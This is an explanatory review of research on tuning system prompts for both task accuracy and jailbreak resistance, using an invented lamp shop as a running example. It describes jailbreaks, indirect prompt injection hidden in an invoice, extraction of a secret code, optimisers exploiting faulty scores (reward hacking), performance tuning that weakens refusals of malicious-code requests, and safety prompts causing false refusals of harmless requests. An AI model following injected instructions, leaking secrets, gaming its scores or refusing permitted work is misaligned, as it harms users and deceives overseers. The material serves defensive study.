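# Optimising system prompts for both task accuracy and jailbreak resistance

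## System prompts, jailbreaks and the two scores

A system prompt is a standing instruction text that a developer places before the user's messages to a language model. It may tell the model which company it works for, what tone to take and which subjects to avoid. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce output its rules forbid, for example by presenting a dangerous request as a scene from a novel. Developers want a system prompt that makes the model good at its task and hard to jailbreak, and researchers have built programs that search for such prompts. These programs need two scores to guide the search, one for task accuracy and one for jailbreak resistance.

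*System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning* (Choi, Baek and Hwang, 2025) represents a model's input as three consecutive pieces of text: the system prompt $s$, a user prompt $u$ that describes the task, and a query $q$ that gives the particular case. The system prompt stays the same while the other two change, so adding one sentence to $s$ can affect every answer the model gives, including answers to questions the prompt's writer did not anticipate.

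Often the wording of the system prompt is the only thing a developer can change. Many businesses rent a model, and the weights (the numbers that training sets) stay with the firm that made it. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason for working on prompts, noting that many applications "simply cannot finetune the weights of the largest or best-performing LLMs". Firms that own the weights edit system prompts too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, saw Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 get somewhat worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely addressed the problem by updating claude.ai's system prompt. It also found that the safety instructions in that prompt helped Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did without any system prompt.

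### One round of a prompt optimiser

A prompt optimiser is a program that proposes new wordings, scores them and builds on the best. Take an invented shop, Harbour Lamps, which runs a chat assistant on a rented model with this system prompt:

> You are the assistant of Harbour Lamps. Answer customers' questions about orders, deliveries and returns. If a parcel arrived damaged, offer the discount code BRIGHT20. Do not reveal the code to anyone else.

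The shop also has 40 old customer questions with the right answers. GEPA, the optimiser that Agrawal and colleagues built, would start by running the model with this prompt on eight or so of them. Six answers are right. The other two are wrong because the model counted the 30-day return period from the order instead of from delivery. The optimiser then gives a language model the current prompt, the failed answers and a note on what went wrong, with an instruction to write a better prompt. The language model returns the old prompt with one more sentence: "The 30-day return period starts on the day of delivery."

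The program then runs the new prompt on the same eight questions. If the score goes up, the new prompt joins a pool of candidates, and the program scores it on a larger set of questions that it keeps for comparing candidates. If the score doesn't go up, the program drops the prompt. The next round picks a candidate from the pool and does the same again, until the budget of model runs is gone. The winner is the prompt with the best average on the comparison set. In symbols, for $n$ questions $q_i$ with right answers $a_i$, the program looks for

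$$s^* = \arg\max_s \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu(\text{model}(s, q_i), a_i)$$

where $\mu$ grades one answer between 0 and 1. That average is the task score, the measure of how well the model does its intended job. For the shop it is the share of customer questions that the model gets right.

The search optimises only what $\mu$ measures. If the Harbour Lamps optimiser tried a wording that omitted the sentence about keeping the code private, and the model answered one more delivery question correctly with it, the optimiser would select that wording.

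In *SPRIG*, Zhang, Ergen and colleagues (2026) search for better system prompts by recombining short components. They sorted 300 system prompts from the literature into nine categories and had GPT-4o generate more, until they had 9,000 components, typically single sentences such as "Let's think step by step". In each round, a small model predicts the quality of each prompt and eliminates the weaker half. The program then mutates and crosses the better prompts, and tests a random 100 of them on 42 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and common sense. After 25 rounds, the best prompts improved on an unoptimised setup by about 10% across three mid-sized open models, though the gains shrank when the researchers moved a prompt to a different model. Two of the nine categories held safety instructions and jailbreak phrases, but the search selected these components only by their effect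 on the average benchmark score.

MetaSPO, by Choi and colleagues, learns from failures, as GEPA does, but in two nested loops. The inner loop improves the user prompt for each task while the system prompt stays fixed. The outer loop collects wrong answers from all the tasks, has a model analyse them, and rewrites the system prompt to work across all the tasks. On 14 tasks not used in the optimisation, the resulting general-purpose prompt averaged 41.4 points, against 32.2 for a default prompt and 35.0 for SPRIG's. However, it scored below the default on both "grounding" tasks (9.5 against 15.1, and 7.7 against 11.6). Another group of tasks is labelled "safety", but its scores also measure agreement with a reference answer, and the tasks include no attacks on the model.

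### Scoring resistance, and why refusal alone is worthless

The usual measure of resistance is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of hostile requests that obtain the forbidden output. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a forbidden behaviour $y$ and $N$ hostile inputs $x_i$ as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer and $c$ is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. They count an attempt as a success even when it is incompetent: a model that writes a faulty keylogger (a program that secretly records typing) has still agreed to write one. This keeps a weak model from looking safe merely because it is weak. A safety score runs the other way, and higher is better. In the simplest case it is one minus the ASR. If 5 of 20 hostile requests get through at Harbour Lamps, the ASR is 25% and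 the safety score 75%.

Replacing the shop's system prompt with "Answer every message with: I cannot help with that" drops the ASR to zero and makes the safety score perfect. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) write in *XSTest* that a model that refuses everything would be "perfectly harmless but also completely useless".

The task score catches a case this crude, because the assistant now gets 0 of 40 customer questions right, but it can easily miss a milder one. Questions about parcels contain few alarming words, so an assistant with an overcautious prompt may answer all 40 correctly and still turn away the customer who asks how to kill the power before changing a bulb. Refusing a harmless request is called a false refusal, and measuring it takes harmless requests that look harmful. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 of them, in ten types. Some use words with a second meaning ("Where can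 I buy a can of coke?"), and others put violence in a safe setting such as a video game. They also wrote 200 unsafe counterparts with as few changes as possible, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The counterparts are necessary because a model that complies with everything would get full marks on the harmless set.

The tension also appears in subtler cases. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how safety training that increases refusals of truly harmful requests can also increase refusals of harmless lookalikes. Anthropic reports that, in recent tests of cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones, which a test of malicious requests alone would have missed.

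### Four different things called security

Papers on prompts use "security" and "safety" for at least four abilities, and the lamp shop's assistant needs all of them. The first is refusing harmful questions that are asked outright, such as how to rewire a lamp so that it shocks the next person to touch it. The second is resisting jailbreaks, such as the same request put into a story about an old electrician's memoirs. The third is resisting indirect prompt injection, where instructions are hidden in a document. For example, a customer might send an innocent question with an invoice that contains, in white text, an instruction to approve a full refund. The fourth is keeping secrets, such as not revealing BRIGHT20 when somebody asks the assistant to translate its instructions into French.

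Security specialists make similar distinctions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST. According to the OECD's summary, it treats direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and misuse as separate categories and also sorts attacks by the property they violate, such as integrity or privacy.

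Success at one of these need not carry over to another, because the model has to recognise a different problem in each. To refuse a plain harmful question, it has to recognise a bad topic, which a jailbreak disguises. A hidden order to approve a refund has a harmless topic, and the problem is where the order came from. A request for a translation is also harmless, except that the text to translate is confidential. A prompt optimiser that trains on harmful questions may therefore find a sentence like "Refuse anything dangerous", which does nothing to stop the model from approving the refund or translating the confidential text.

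*SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest numbers comparing plain harmful questions with jailbreaks. It contains about 21,000 harmful questions in 66 categories, plus 5,000 "attack-enhanced" versions that wrap such questions in known jailbreak techniques. The safety rate of Google's Gemini model of the time was far lower on the wrapped set than on the plain one, at roughly 20%. Part of that drop comes from how the wrapped set was built. Li and colleagues started with about 240,000 wrapped questions and kept the 5,000 that drew unsafe answers from the most models, so the set shows how badly models can do, not how well a typical attack works. The wrapping did not hurt all models equally, and Claude 2 had the best results on both sets.

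Resistance to one jailbreak is a poor guide to resistance to another. Using HarmBench, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, Mazeika and colleagues tested 33 models against 18 attack methods, including plain requests. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked on every model. They also trained a model specifically against GCG, an attack that appends a computer-generated string of characters to the request. GCG's attack success rate on that model was only 5.9%, but the protection was weaker against attacks that work differently, such as those in which a second model keeps rephrasing the request. There is no obvious reason to expect a system prompt, which only adds instructions, to protect more broadly than training that changes the model's weights.

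Current models show the same unevenness across kinds of security, which a single security score would hide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results for harmful requests, harmless requests and prompt injection separately. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it was Anthropic's most robust model yet on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

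Mazeika and colleagues also split HarmBench's behaviours into 100 for validation and 410 for testing, and forbid tuning on the test set. An optimiser with access to the test behaviours can write a system prompt that names each one, and the prompt's ASR on those behaviours would then be a poor guide to its ASR on others.

### Judge models and their mistakes

Researchers use a judge model, a language model that reads each answer and labels it, to supply the $c$ in the formula for ASR, because a person can't label thousands of answers per round. Mazeika and colleagues adapted Llama 2 13B for this, and Li and colleagues adapted Mistral 7B. An older method searches the answer for phrases like "I cannot", but it is fragile. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the permitted length of the answers could shift the ASR measured this way by up to 30%.

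In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight judges the same 900 answers and grading instructions, and the share that each judge labelled as complying with a harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, one small judge (Llama-3.1-8B) never used the label "comply" but still agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the answers, because most were refusals, which are easy to recognise. The small judges tended to mislabel harmful answers as evasive when the harmful content was inside a story or a historical account. Leaving out the three small judges reduced the gap between the highest and lowest rates on the first set from about 25-fold to 2-fold, so much of the disagreement depends on which judges are chosen.

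*The Missing Compliance Class* is about judges that miss harmful answers, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents judges that flag harmless ones. The researchers behind the second paper compared four specialised safety judges with human labels on 6,642 answers to attacks, and found the judges on average only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result does not measure how accurate judges are in general. The study's finding about the Best-of-N attack is more worrying for optimisers. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. It looked like the strongest attack in one comparison, but became the weakest once the researchers corrected for false alarms, because its many tries had mostly found the judge's errors.

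A prompt optimiser also picks the highest-scoring of many candidates, so it will probably favour prompts that the judge mistakenly scores too highly. Suppose one wording makes the shop's assistant begin harmful answers with a disclaimer. A judge that mistakes disclaimers for evasion will rate that prompt as safer, even though the customer gets the same harmful instructions as before.

Other evidence is more encouraging. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, added text around 600 replies without changing the replies themselves, and the verdicts of most of their eight judges barely changed. Among the more vulnerable judges, additions that changed only the tone flipped at most 2.1% of verdicts. In a multilingual jailbreak test, *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that GPT-4o marked 150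 of 300 answers unsafe where people marked 136. These totals are close, though they can hide disagreement about individual answers. Even so, an ASR means little without the name of the judge, and comparing ASRs from different judges is close to meaningless.

### Putting the two scores together

Suppose the optimiser has produced three prompts for Harbour Lamps. Prompt A scores 90 on the task and 70 on safety, prompt B scores 84 and 88, and prompt C scores 80 and 85.

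A weighted sum turns the scores into one number by multiplying each by a weight and adding. With equal weights, B wins with 86 points against 80 for A and 82.5 for C. If the task counts for 80% and safety for 20%, A wins with 86 against 84.8 for B. (SPRIG's plain average is a weighted sum with 42 equal weights, none of them on safety.)

A minimum level is a value that one score must reach while the optimiser maximises the other. If the shop requires a safety score of at least 85, A is ruled out, and B is chosen over C because it has the higher task score.

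A prompt is on the Pareto front if no other candidate does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. Here the front consists of A and B, because B beats C on both scores, and the shop chooses between A and B. Maximising a weighted sum of the scores can miss some prompts on a front, whatever the weights.

GEPA, short for "Genetic-Pareto", builds its Pareto front across individual questions rather than across separate objectives such as accuracy and safety. It compares prompts on each question using the same score and keeps those that do best on at least some questions, so that the search doesn't get stuck on a single prompt that did well early. It optimises for safety only if the score includes safety.

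## What tuning for performance alone does to safety

A search that ignores safety could lower it, leave it unchanged or even raise it. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2026), Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues found that much depends on which performance score guides the search. They started from the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and had TextGrad, an optimiser that revises a prompt using written feedback from a language model, rewrite it over 50 steps. GPT-4.1 both answered the requests and rewrote the prompt. Each step used ten HarmBench requests and the scores of GPT-4.1's answers to them. Another 300 HarmBench requests were kept for measuring the ASR. All the requests were harmful questions asked outright, so the results concern plain refusal and not jailbreaks.

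They ran this search with three different scores from two reward models, which are models trained to rate answers. One model scored general helpfulness and correctness, and the other provided a second helpfulness score.

| Score that guided the search | ASR at the start | Highest ASR afterwards | Score at the start | Average score during the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
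| Correctness | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Helpfulness, second reward model | 0.08 | 0.24 | −1.67 | 3.68 |

All three searches raised their target scores. With general helpfulness as the target, the model complied with about 21 of the 300 harmful requests at the start and no more than about 15 at any later step. With correctness as the target, it complied with about 80 at the worst step, and the score rose slightly.

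Zhao and colleagues think that the general helpfulness score already rewards refusing harmful requests, so optimising for it also improves safety. Optimising for either of the two narrower scores lacks this side effect. For example, if someone asks the Harbour Lamps assistant how to rewire a lamp so that it shocks the next person to touch it, a correctness score would reward a wiring guide and give a refusal no credit.

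### How far the explanation holds

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because Zhao and colleagues infer the reward models' preferences from the ASR results. A direct test would check whether each reward model scores a refusal or a competent answer higher for the same harmful request.

Another possible explanation for the first run is GPT-4.1's own safety training. After the first batch of harmful requests, it immediately rewrote the prompt to put safety first, and it might have done so under almost any score. But GPT-4.1 also did the rewriting in the other two runs, so its training can't explain why they went differently. Probably GPT-4.1 tends to be cautious when rewriting prompts, but a score that keeps penalising refusals can overcome that tendency. The researchers ran each search only once, so luck may also account for some of the difference.

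A bigger limitation is that Zhao and colleagues trained only on harmful requests, so a correctness score directly discouraged refusal. Harbour Lamps would train on questions about parcels, where refusing harm and answering correctly never conflict, so the same score might have little effect on the ASR. The experiment is closer to a worst case for tuning on correctness alone than to a typical tuning run.

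It also contains no ordinary tasks. "Helpfulness" here means the rated helpfulness of answers to harmful requests, so it isn't a useful task score. The researchers didn't measure false refusals either, so the safer prompt from the first run may have made the model refuse more requests of every kind.

The reported change in ASR needs some care too. Zhao and colleagues define it as

$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max(\text{ASR}_1, \dots, \text{ASR}_T) - \text{ASR}_0$$

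where $\text{ASR}_0$ is the starting value and $T$ the number of steps. They take the maximum because a developer might stop the search at any step. But the highest of 50 noisy readings will usually exceed the starting value even if nothing has changed. If the true ASR stayed at 0.07 and each reading were an independent sample of 300 requests, the highest reading would typically be around 0.10. Peaks of 0.24 and 0.27 are well above that. Still, one bad prompt out of 50 is enough to produce a peak, and the developer might never have selected that prompt. (The ASR went up in 59% of the steps with correctness and in 49% with general helpfulness, which is only a faint sign of a steady drift.)

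The same definition makes the result of the general helpfulness run stronger, because a maximum of 0.05 means that all 50 rewritten prompts did at least slightly better than the original.

So a developer can't assume that tuning for a performance score leaves safety unchanged, and tuning for two scores with similar names can have opposite effects on safety. Someone who tampers with the feedback can also deliberately steer the search towards unsafe prompts.

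### Finding the damage in the prompt

One advantage of prompt tuning over training the weights here is that people can read the result. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) ran GEPA with deliberately faulty scores. In one of their three settings, users ask whether a delusional idea is true, such as that the new streetlights are watching them. The score rewarded a sensible answer when the user tended to distrust AI, but rewarded agreeing with the delusion when the user trusted AI uncritically.

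Tuning on the faulty scores generally made the model exploit the fault more often and do worse on the intended goal. The optimised prompts often described the exploit in plain language. The researchers then told a language model which exploit to look for and had it delete the passages describing it. This reduced the exploitation and raised the true score, but lowered the faulty score somewhat.

In the runs behind these before-and-after results, the optimiser was told to look for exploits, so the results don't show how often GEPA would find one unprompted. None of the exploits was a jailbreak, but the practical lesson probably still applies, and a developer should read the winning prompt for lines such as "never refuse". Reading it helps less when the optimiser has removed something. If the optimiser drops the sentence that keeps BRIGHT20 private, the new prompt contains no bad line to delete,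 and the developer has to compare it with the old one.

### When a weak agent looks secure

Both of these experiments rewarded bad behaviour during the search, one through harmful requests and the other through a faulty score. More commonly, a developer tunes an assistant on harmless tasks, and attackers target it later. Imran Ahamed (2026) tested this case in a blog post, *Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?* DSPy is a framework for building programs from language model calls, and it includes several prompt optimisers. Ahamed used them on an agent (a model that can operate tools) that answers questions about a calendar, an inbox and some files.

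The attacks came from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Ahamed tuned the agent on harmless, machine-written questions, then tested three versions of it (untuned, and tuned with each of two optimisers) on five user tasks with one attacker's goal and two attacks, for a total of 30 runs. All runs used GPT-4o-mini.

Before tuning, the agent completed none of the user tasks, but it resisted the easier attack every time and the harder attack 80% of the time. BootstrapFewShot, an optimiser that adds worked examples to the prompt, raised task success to 60% under the easier attack without reducing resistance to it. Under the harder attack, resistance fell to 60% with both optimisers tested.

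Each of those percentages comes from five runs, so the fall from 80% to 60% means that the agent resisted in four runs before tuning and three afterwards. In June 2026 Ahamed added results from two more random seeds and a third optimiser, GEPA, and withdrew the original ranking of the optimisers. Averaged over three seeds, resistance to the harder attack was 60% with BootstrapFewShot and 73% with each of the other two optimisers, compared with 80% without tuning. Ahamed reasonably calls this trend suggestive. If 80% stands for 12 of 15 runs and 60% for 9 of 15, two equally resistant agents would still differ by at least that much about four times in ten.

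The untuned agent is more instructive than the trend. It resisted most attacks while being unable to do its job, and these two facts are probably connected. An attack on an agent succeeds only if the agent follows the hidden instruction and also manages to carry it out:

$$\text{ASR} = f \times c$$

Here $f$ is the share of attacks in which the agent starts following the attacker, and $c$ is the share of those in which it reaches the attacker's goal. Suppose Harbour Lamps gives its assistant a refund tool, and 20 customers send invoices with a hidden order to approve a refund. The assistant falls for 10 of them, but it fills in the refund form correctly in only 2 of those 10 cases. The ASR is 10%. The shop then tunes the prompt on honest refund requests, and the assistant learns to use the form. It falls for the same 10 invoices and now completes 9 of the refunds, so the ASR is 45%. The assistant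 is exactly as gullible as before. (The shop has still lost more money, so the higher ASR is a real increase in risk.)

Researchers at Meta measured the two stages separately in *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025). They planted instructions in posts and comments on copies of two websites, then recorded whether an agent began to follow them and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini, the model that Ahamed used, began to follow the instructions in 33.3% of cases but achieved the goal in only 2.4%. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 85.7% and 16.7%. GPT-4o-mini therefore completed about 7% of the attacks it began, and o1 about 19%.

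The abstract of a later version of *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence". It is unreliable because every improvement in the model or the prompt erodes it. The models *WASP* tested date from early 2025, and agents have since become far better at finishing long tasks. *AgentDojo* reports the same pattern: models that did badly on the user's tasks often failed at the attacker's goal even when the injection had worked.

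Incapacity doesn't explain all of Ahamed's results. The untuned agent carried out the attacker's goal in one of its five runs under the harder attack. Incapacity also can't fully account for the perfect record against the easier attack of the tuned agent, which could do most of its tasks. Its record is therefore better evidence of security than the untuned agent's equally perfect one, although it still comes from a handful of tasks.

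A fairer baseline would be a hand-written prompt that does the tasks about as well as the tuned one. If attacks still succeed more often against the tuned agent, greater ability is not the reason. It would also help to record when the agent starts to follow an attacker, as Evtimov and colleagues did. HarmBench mostly avoids this problem because it also counts incompetent attempts, so greater skill alone can't explain the rising attack success rates in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

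### Agents tuned only for coding

Ahamed looked for a published study of the same question and found none that addressed it directly. Researchers at Intuit also ran accuracy-only searches, as baselines for a method that alternates between accuracy and safety, and another accuracy-only search covered the software around a prompt. The closest scholarly work on agents is *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which studies agents that improve themselves. It doesn't tune a system prompt, but two of its experiments come close to doing so, and both measure responses to plain requests for malicious code.

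In the first, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for a better workflow, the sequence of model calls that produces an answer. It used the model Qwen2.5-72B and optimised only for success on ordinary programming problems. The share of malicious requests that the system refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the ASR rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The ASR probably rose because the system refused less often, rather than because it became more skilled. Refusals fell by about 31 percentage points and the ASR rose by about 29, so the share of requests that the system neither refused nor succeeded at hardly changed.

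The winning workflow generated three answers independently and then had the model pick the best one. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step could favour a more detailed and more dangerous answer. In one case, the model chose code that communicated with an attacker's server over code that only printed a message claiming to do so.

Making three attempts could by itself greatly reduce refusals. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of the time, and the last step always chose an answer over a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did, which is $0.363^3$, or about 4.8% of the time. The measured figure is 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are surely not independent, so the close match is partly luck. But the calculation shows that refusals can fall sharply without any change in a prompt's wording, which limits what this experiment can show about system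 prompts.

The second experiment is more relevant because it changed the text in the model's input. An agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. Shao and colleagues then added those strategies to the model's input and asked it for malicious code. Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the ASR rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the model did not refuse, but the attack still failed, so the rise in ASR understates the drop in refusals.

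This is the best evidence in this group that text tuned only for performance can weaken refusals, even when nothing in the tuning was harmful. However, the comparison is between strategies and no strategies, so any long block of coding advice might have had the same effect, even if no optimiser had selected it for performance.

Training on harmless data can weaken refusals as well. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 versions of eight chat models, each trained further on harmless data. Even the versions that complied with most harmful requests still distinguished them internally from harmless ones. If tuning a prompt weakens refusals in a similar way, which nobody has shown, adding a safety reminder to the prompt might restore some of them.

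Shao and colleagues tried reminding the agent that its stored strategies were "for reference only" and that it must decide for itself in each case. This raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9% and lowered the attack success rate from 20.6% to 13.1%, but both were still far from the 99.4% and 0.6% measured without the strategies.

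## How safety instructions affect harmless requests

When a developer adds "refuse dangerous requests" to a system prompt, the model usually refuses more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, examined the internal workings of eight small chat models to find out why. A safety prompt might help a model recognise harm, or the model might already recognise harm without the prompt, which might only make it more likely to refuse.

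The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that shared a verb, such as disposing of evidence and disposing of recyclable materials. They gave each model every question without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts. They recorded the model's hidden state at the end of the input, the list of numbers from which it computes the next word, and plotted these states in two dimensions.

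Even without a safety prompt, a straight line separated most of the harmful questions from the harmless ones. Adding a safety prompt moved both groups in similar directions, usually towards the region where the model refuses more often, without visibly widening the gap between them. The answers changed accordingly. With Llama 2's standard safety prompt, the eight models complied with an average of 5% of harmful questions, down from 37%, but refused 8% of harmless ones, up from about 1%.

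The effect of a safety prompt on refusals of harmless questions varied a lot between models. Llama 2's chat model complied with none of the harmful questions even without the prompt, so adding it could not improve safety on those questions, but it raised refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%. On OpenChat 3.5, a much less cautious model, the same prompt cut compliance with harmful questions from 67% to 12% and raised refusals of harmless ones only from 0% to 2%.

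One weakness is that the researchers removed harmless questions that GPT-3.5 refused. The remaining harmless questions were already easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, so a prompt could improve recognition only slightly. A prompt might help more with ambiguous questions.

### The same shift in current models

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, reached a similar conclusion from behaviour alone. They tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with 72 system prompts that set different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harm or asking for clarification. Their analysis uses two quantities from signal detection theory. If $H$ is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $F$ is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, then

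$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). A higher $d'$ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower $c$ means that it refuses more of everything.

Prompts about refusing harm gave an average $c$ of 0.30, against 0.55 for prompts about answering directly, and $c$ was lower in all 13 models. The type of prompt had a much smaller and less consistent effect on $d'$, which depended mainly on the model. At a typical $d'$ of about 2.4, lowering $c$ from 0.55 to 0.30 raises the refusal rate from 74% to 81% for harmful requests and from 4% to 7% for harmless ones. More detailed instructions also lowered $c$ without reliably raising $d'$, although some of the detailed prompts included explicit warnings against refusing harmless requests.

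The evidence on the strongest models is thin, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three proprietary ones on only 28 to 30 requests each. Their first-pass judge, Llama-3.1-8B, did badly in Bin Safi's comparison of judges, and a human rater agreed with only 72 of the 105 final labels on the proprietary models' answers. The shift in $c$ is still clear in the ten open models that answered all 850 requests.

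Two other experiments provide enough data to calculate the same quantities. *PsychoSafe* (2026) added a safety prompt to Qwen3.5-27B and tested it on XSTest's harmless lookalikes and their harmful counterparts. *The Safety Operator* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's small Gemma 3 1B with and without a one-sentence safety instruction. Both used plain harmful requests.

| Model | Safety instruction | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
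|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | no | 59.0% | 13.2% | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | yes | 78.5% | 24.0% | 1.50 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 1B | no | 73.5% | 11.6% | 1.82 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | yes | 86.2% | 19.6% | 1.95 | −0.12 |

In both models the instruction lowered $c$ by 0.4 or more and raised $d'$ by less than 0.2. So the instruction may have helped the models separate the two kinds of request a little, but most of what it did was make them refuse more. (With only 450 requests, the rise in Qwen's $d'$ could easily be chance.)

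A safety prompt can make a model refuse more harmless requests, even if it rarely refused them before. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) studies requests that are harmful only when the model combines pieces of information from a long text. A system prompt asking the model to consider the harm of the combined information made all three tested models safer. However, on 100 harmless but sensitive queries, asked at three context lengths, it raised the rate of complete refusal from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-oss-20b.

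Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, and that Opus 5 had among the lowest false refusal rates of any recent model. GPT-5.2 also started with a low rate, though, so developers should measure false refusals again after adding safety instructions. Some false refusals come from safeguards outside the system prompt, and rewording the prompt won't remove them. According to OpenAI, the cybersecurity safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but they can also disrupt harmless users' work, and those users may then retry on a less capable model.

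Lowering $c$ is the easy way for a prompt optimiser to improve the safety score, unless false refusals count against the prompt.

### Pushing harmful and harmless requests apart

If a model's internal representations already separate harmful requests from harmless ones, a better prompt could move the two groups in opposite directions. Zheng and colleagues built Directed Representation Optimization (DRO) to do this.

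DRO starts by finding the refusal direction. It takes the hidden states from the 200 questions, with and without the safety prompts, and compresses each state $x$ to four numbers, $g(x)$. It then fits a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting probabilities, to how often the model refused:

$$f_r(x) = w_r^\top g(x) + b_r$$

A higher $f_r$ means that a refusal is more likely, and $w_r$ is the direction in which refusals increase fastest.

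The next step is to train the safety prompt. A model converts each piece of its prompt into a list of numbers before doing anything else with it. DRO starts with the numbers for a human-written prompt and adjusts them directly, leaving the model's weights alone. If $x_0$ is a question's hidden state with the original prompt and $x_\theta$ its state with the adjusted one, the main loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\Delta) & \text{if the question is harmful} \\ -\log (1-\sigma(\Delta)) & \text{if it is harmless} \end{cases} \qquad \Delta = f_r(x_\theta) - f_r(x_0)$$

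where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training lowers the loss by making $\Delta$ positive for harmful questions and negative for harmless ones.

Suppose the Harbour Lamps assistant gets two questions, one about rewiring a lamp to shock somebody and one about switching off the power before changing a bulb. If the prompt doesn't change, $\Delta$ is 0 and each question contributes a loss of 0.69. If a new prompt pushes both towards refusal by 2, the loss for the harmful question falls to 0.13, but the loss for the harmless one rises to 2.13. The average loss is then 1.13, which is higher than with the unchanged prompt. DRO therefore penalises prompts that push harmful and harmless questions alike towards refusal, as ordinary safety prompts do.

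The method has two more terms. One works like $\mathcal{L}_r$ but uses a direction for harmfulness instead of refusal, and removing it made little difference. The other discourages changes to the hidden state outside the four numbers. Removing this second term cut the models' win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of answers to ordinary instructions, from 63.5% to 52.6%.

Starting from Llama 2's safety prompt, DRO lowered average compliance with plain harmful requests from 9.8% to 1.6% on one test set and from 10.3% to 1.4% on another. Refusals of 100 new harmless questions fell from 7.1% to 2.0%, and the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 62.5% to 63.5%. Compliance with requests that included GCG jailbreak strings fell from 13.3% to 3.1%, but the strings came from an attack on Llama 2 and nobody had adapted them to the new prompts. The models are old and small (7 billion parameters), so the numbers are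 mainly of historical interest, but they do show that one fixed prompt can improve both safety and helpfulness.

DRO produces trained numbers rather than text. When Zheng and colleagues looked for the words closest to those numbers, they found almost exactly the original prompt. The improvement came from adjustments too small to express in words, so a company that rents its model and can send it only text cannot use them.

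Dherin and colleagues got closer to a usable text. Their method strengthens a safety instruction's internal effect on harmful requests and suppresses it on harmless ones, with an adjustable weight on the suppression. When the weight was very low, Gemma's ASR fell below 2%, but the model refused more than half of the harmless requests. With a moderate weight, the best set of trained numbers cut the ASR by 3.9 percentage points and false refusals by 4.0. The best readable text they found to append to the instruction cut the ASR by 3.0 points and false refusals by 0.8, but the confidence interval for false refusals ran from a fall of 9.6 points to a rise of 7.9. Of 65 readable candidates that improved both scores during the search, only 31 did so on new requests. The evidence that a written prompt can improve both is therefore much weaker than the evidence for trained numbers, and even the search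 for readable text needed access to the model's internals.

### A defence computed for each request

DRO uses the same prompt for every request, whereas *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DDPO, a method that computes a new addition for each one. DDPO first finds the model layer where the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests differ most, typically about two thirds to four fifths of the way through. A small neural network takes the request's hidden state at that layer as input and produces a single list of numbers, which DDPO inserts into the model's processing at the same point. The researchers train this network to steer the model towards refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones helpfully, and they leave the model's own weights unchanged.

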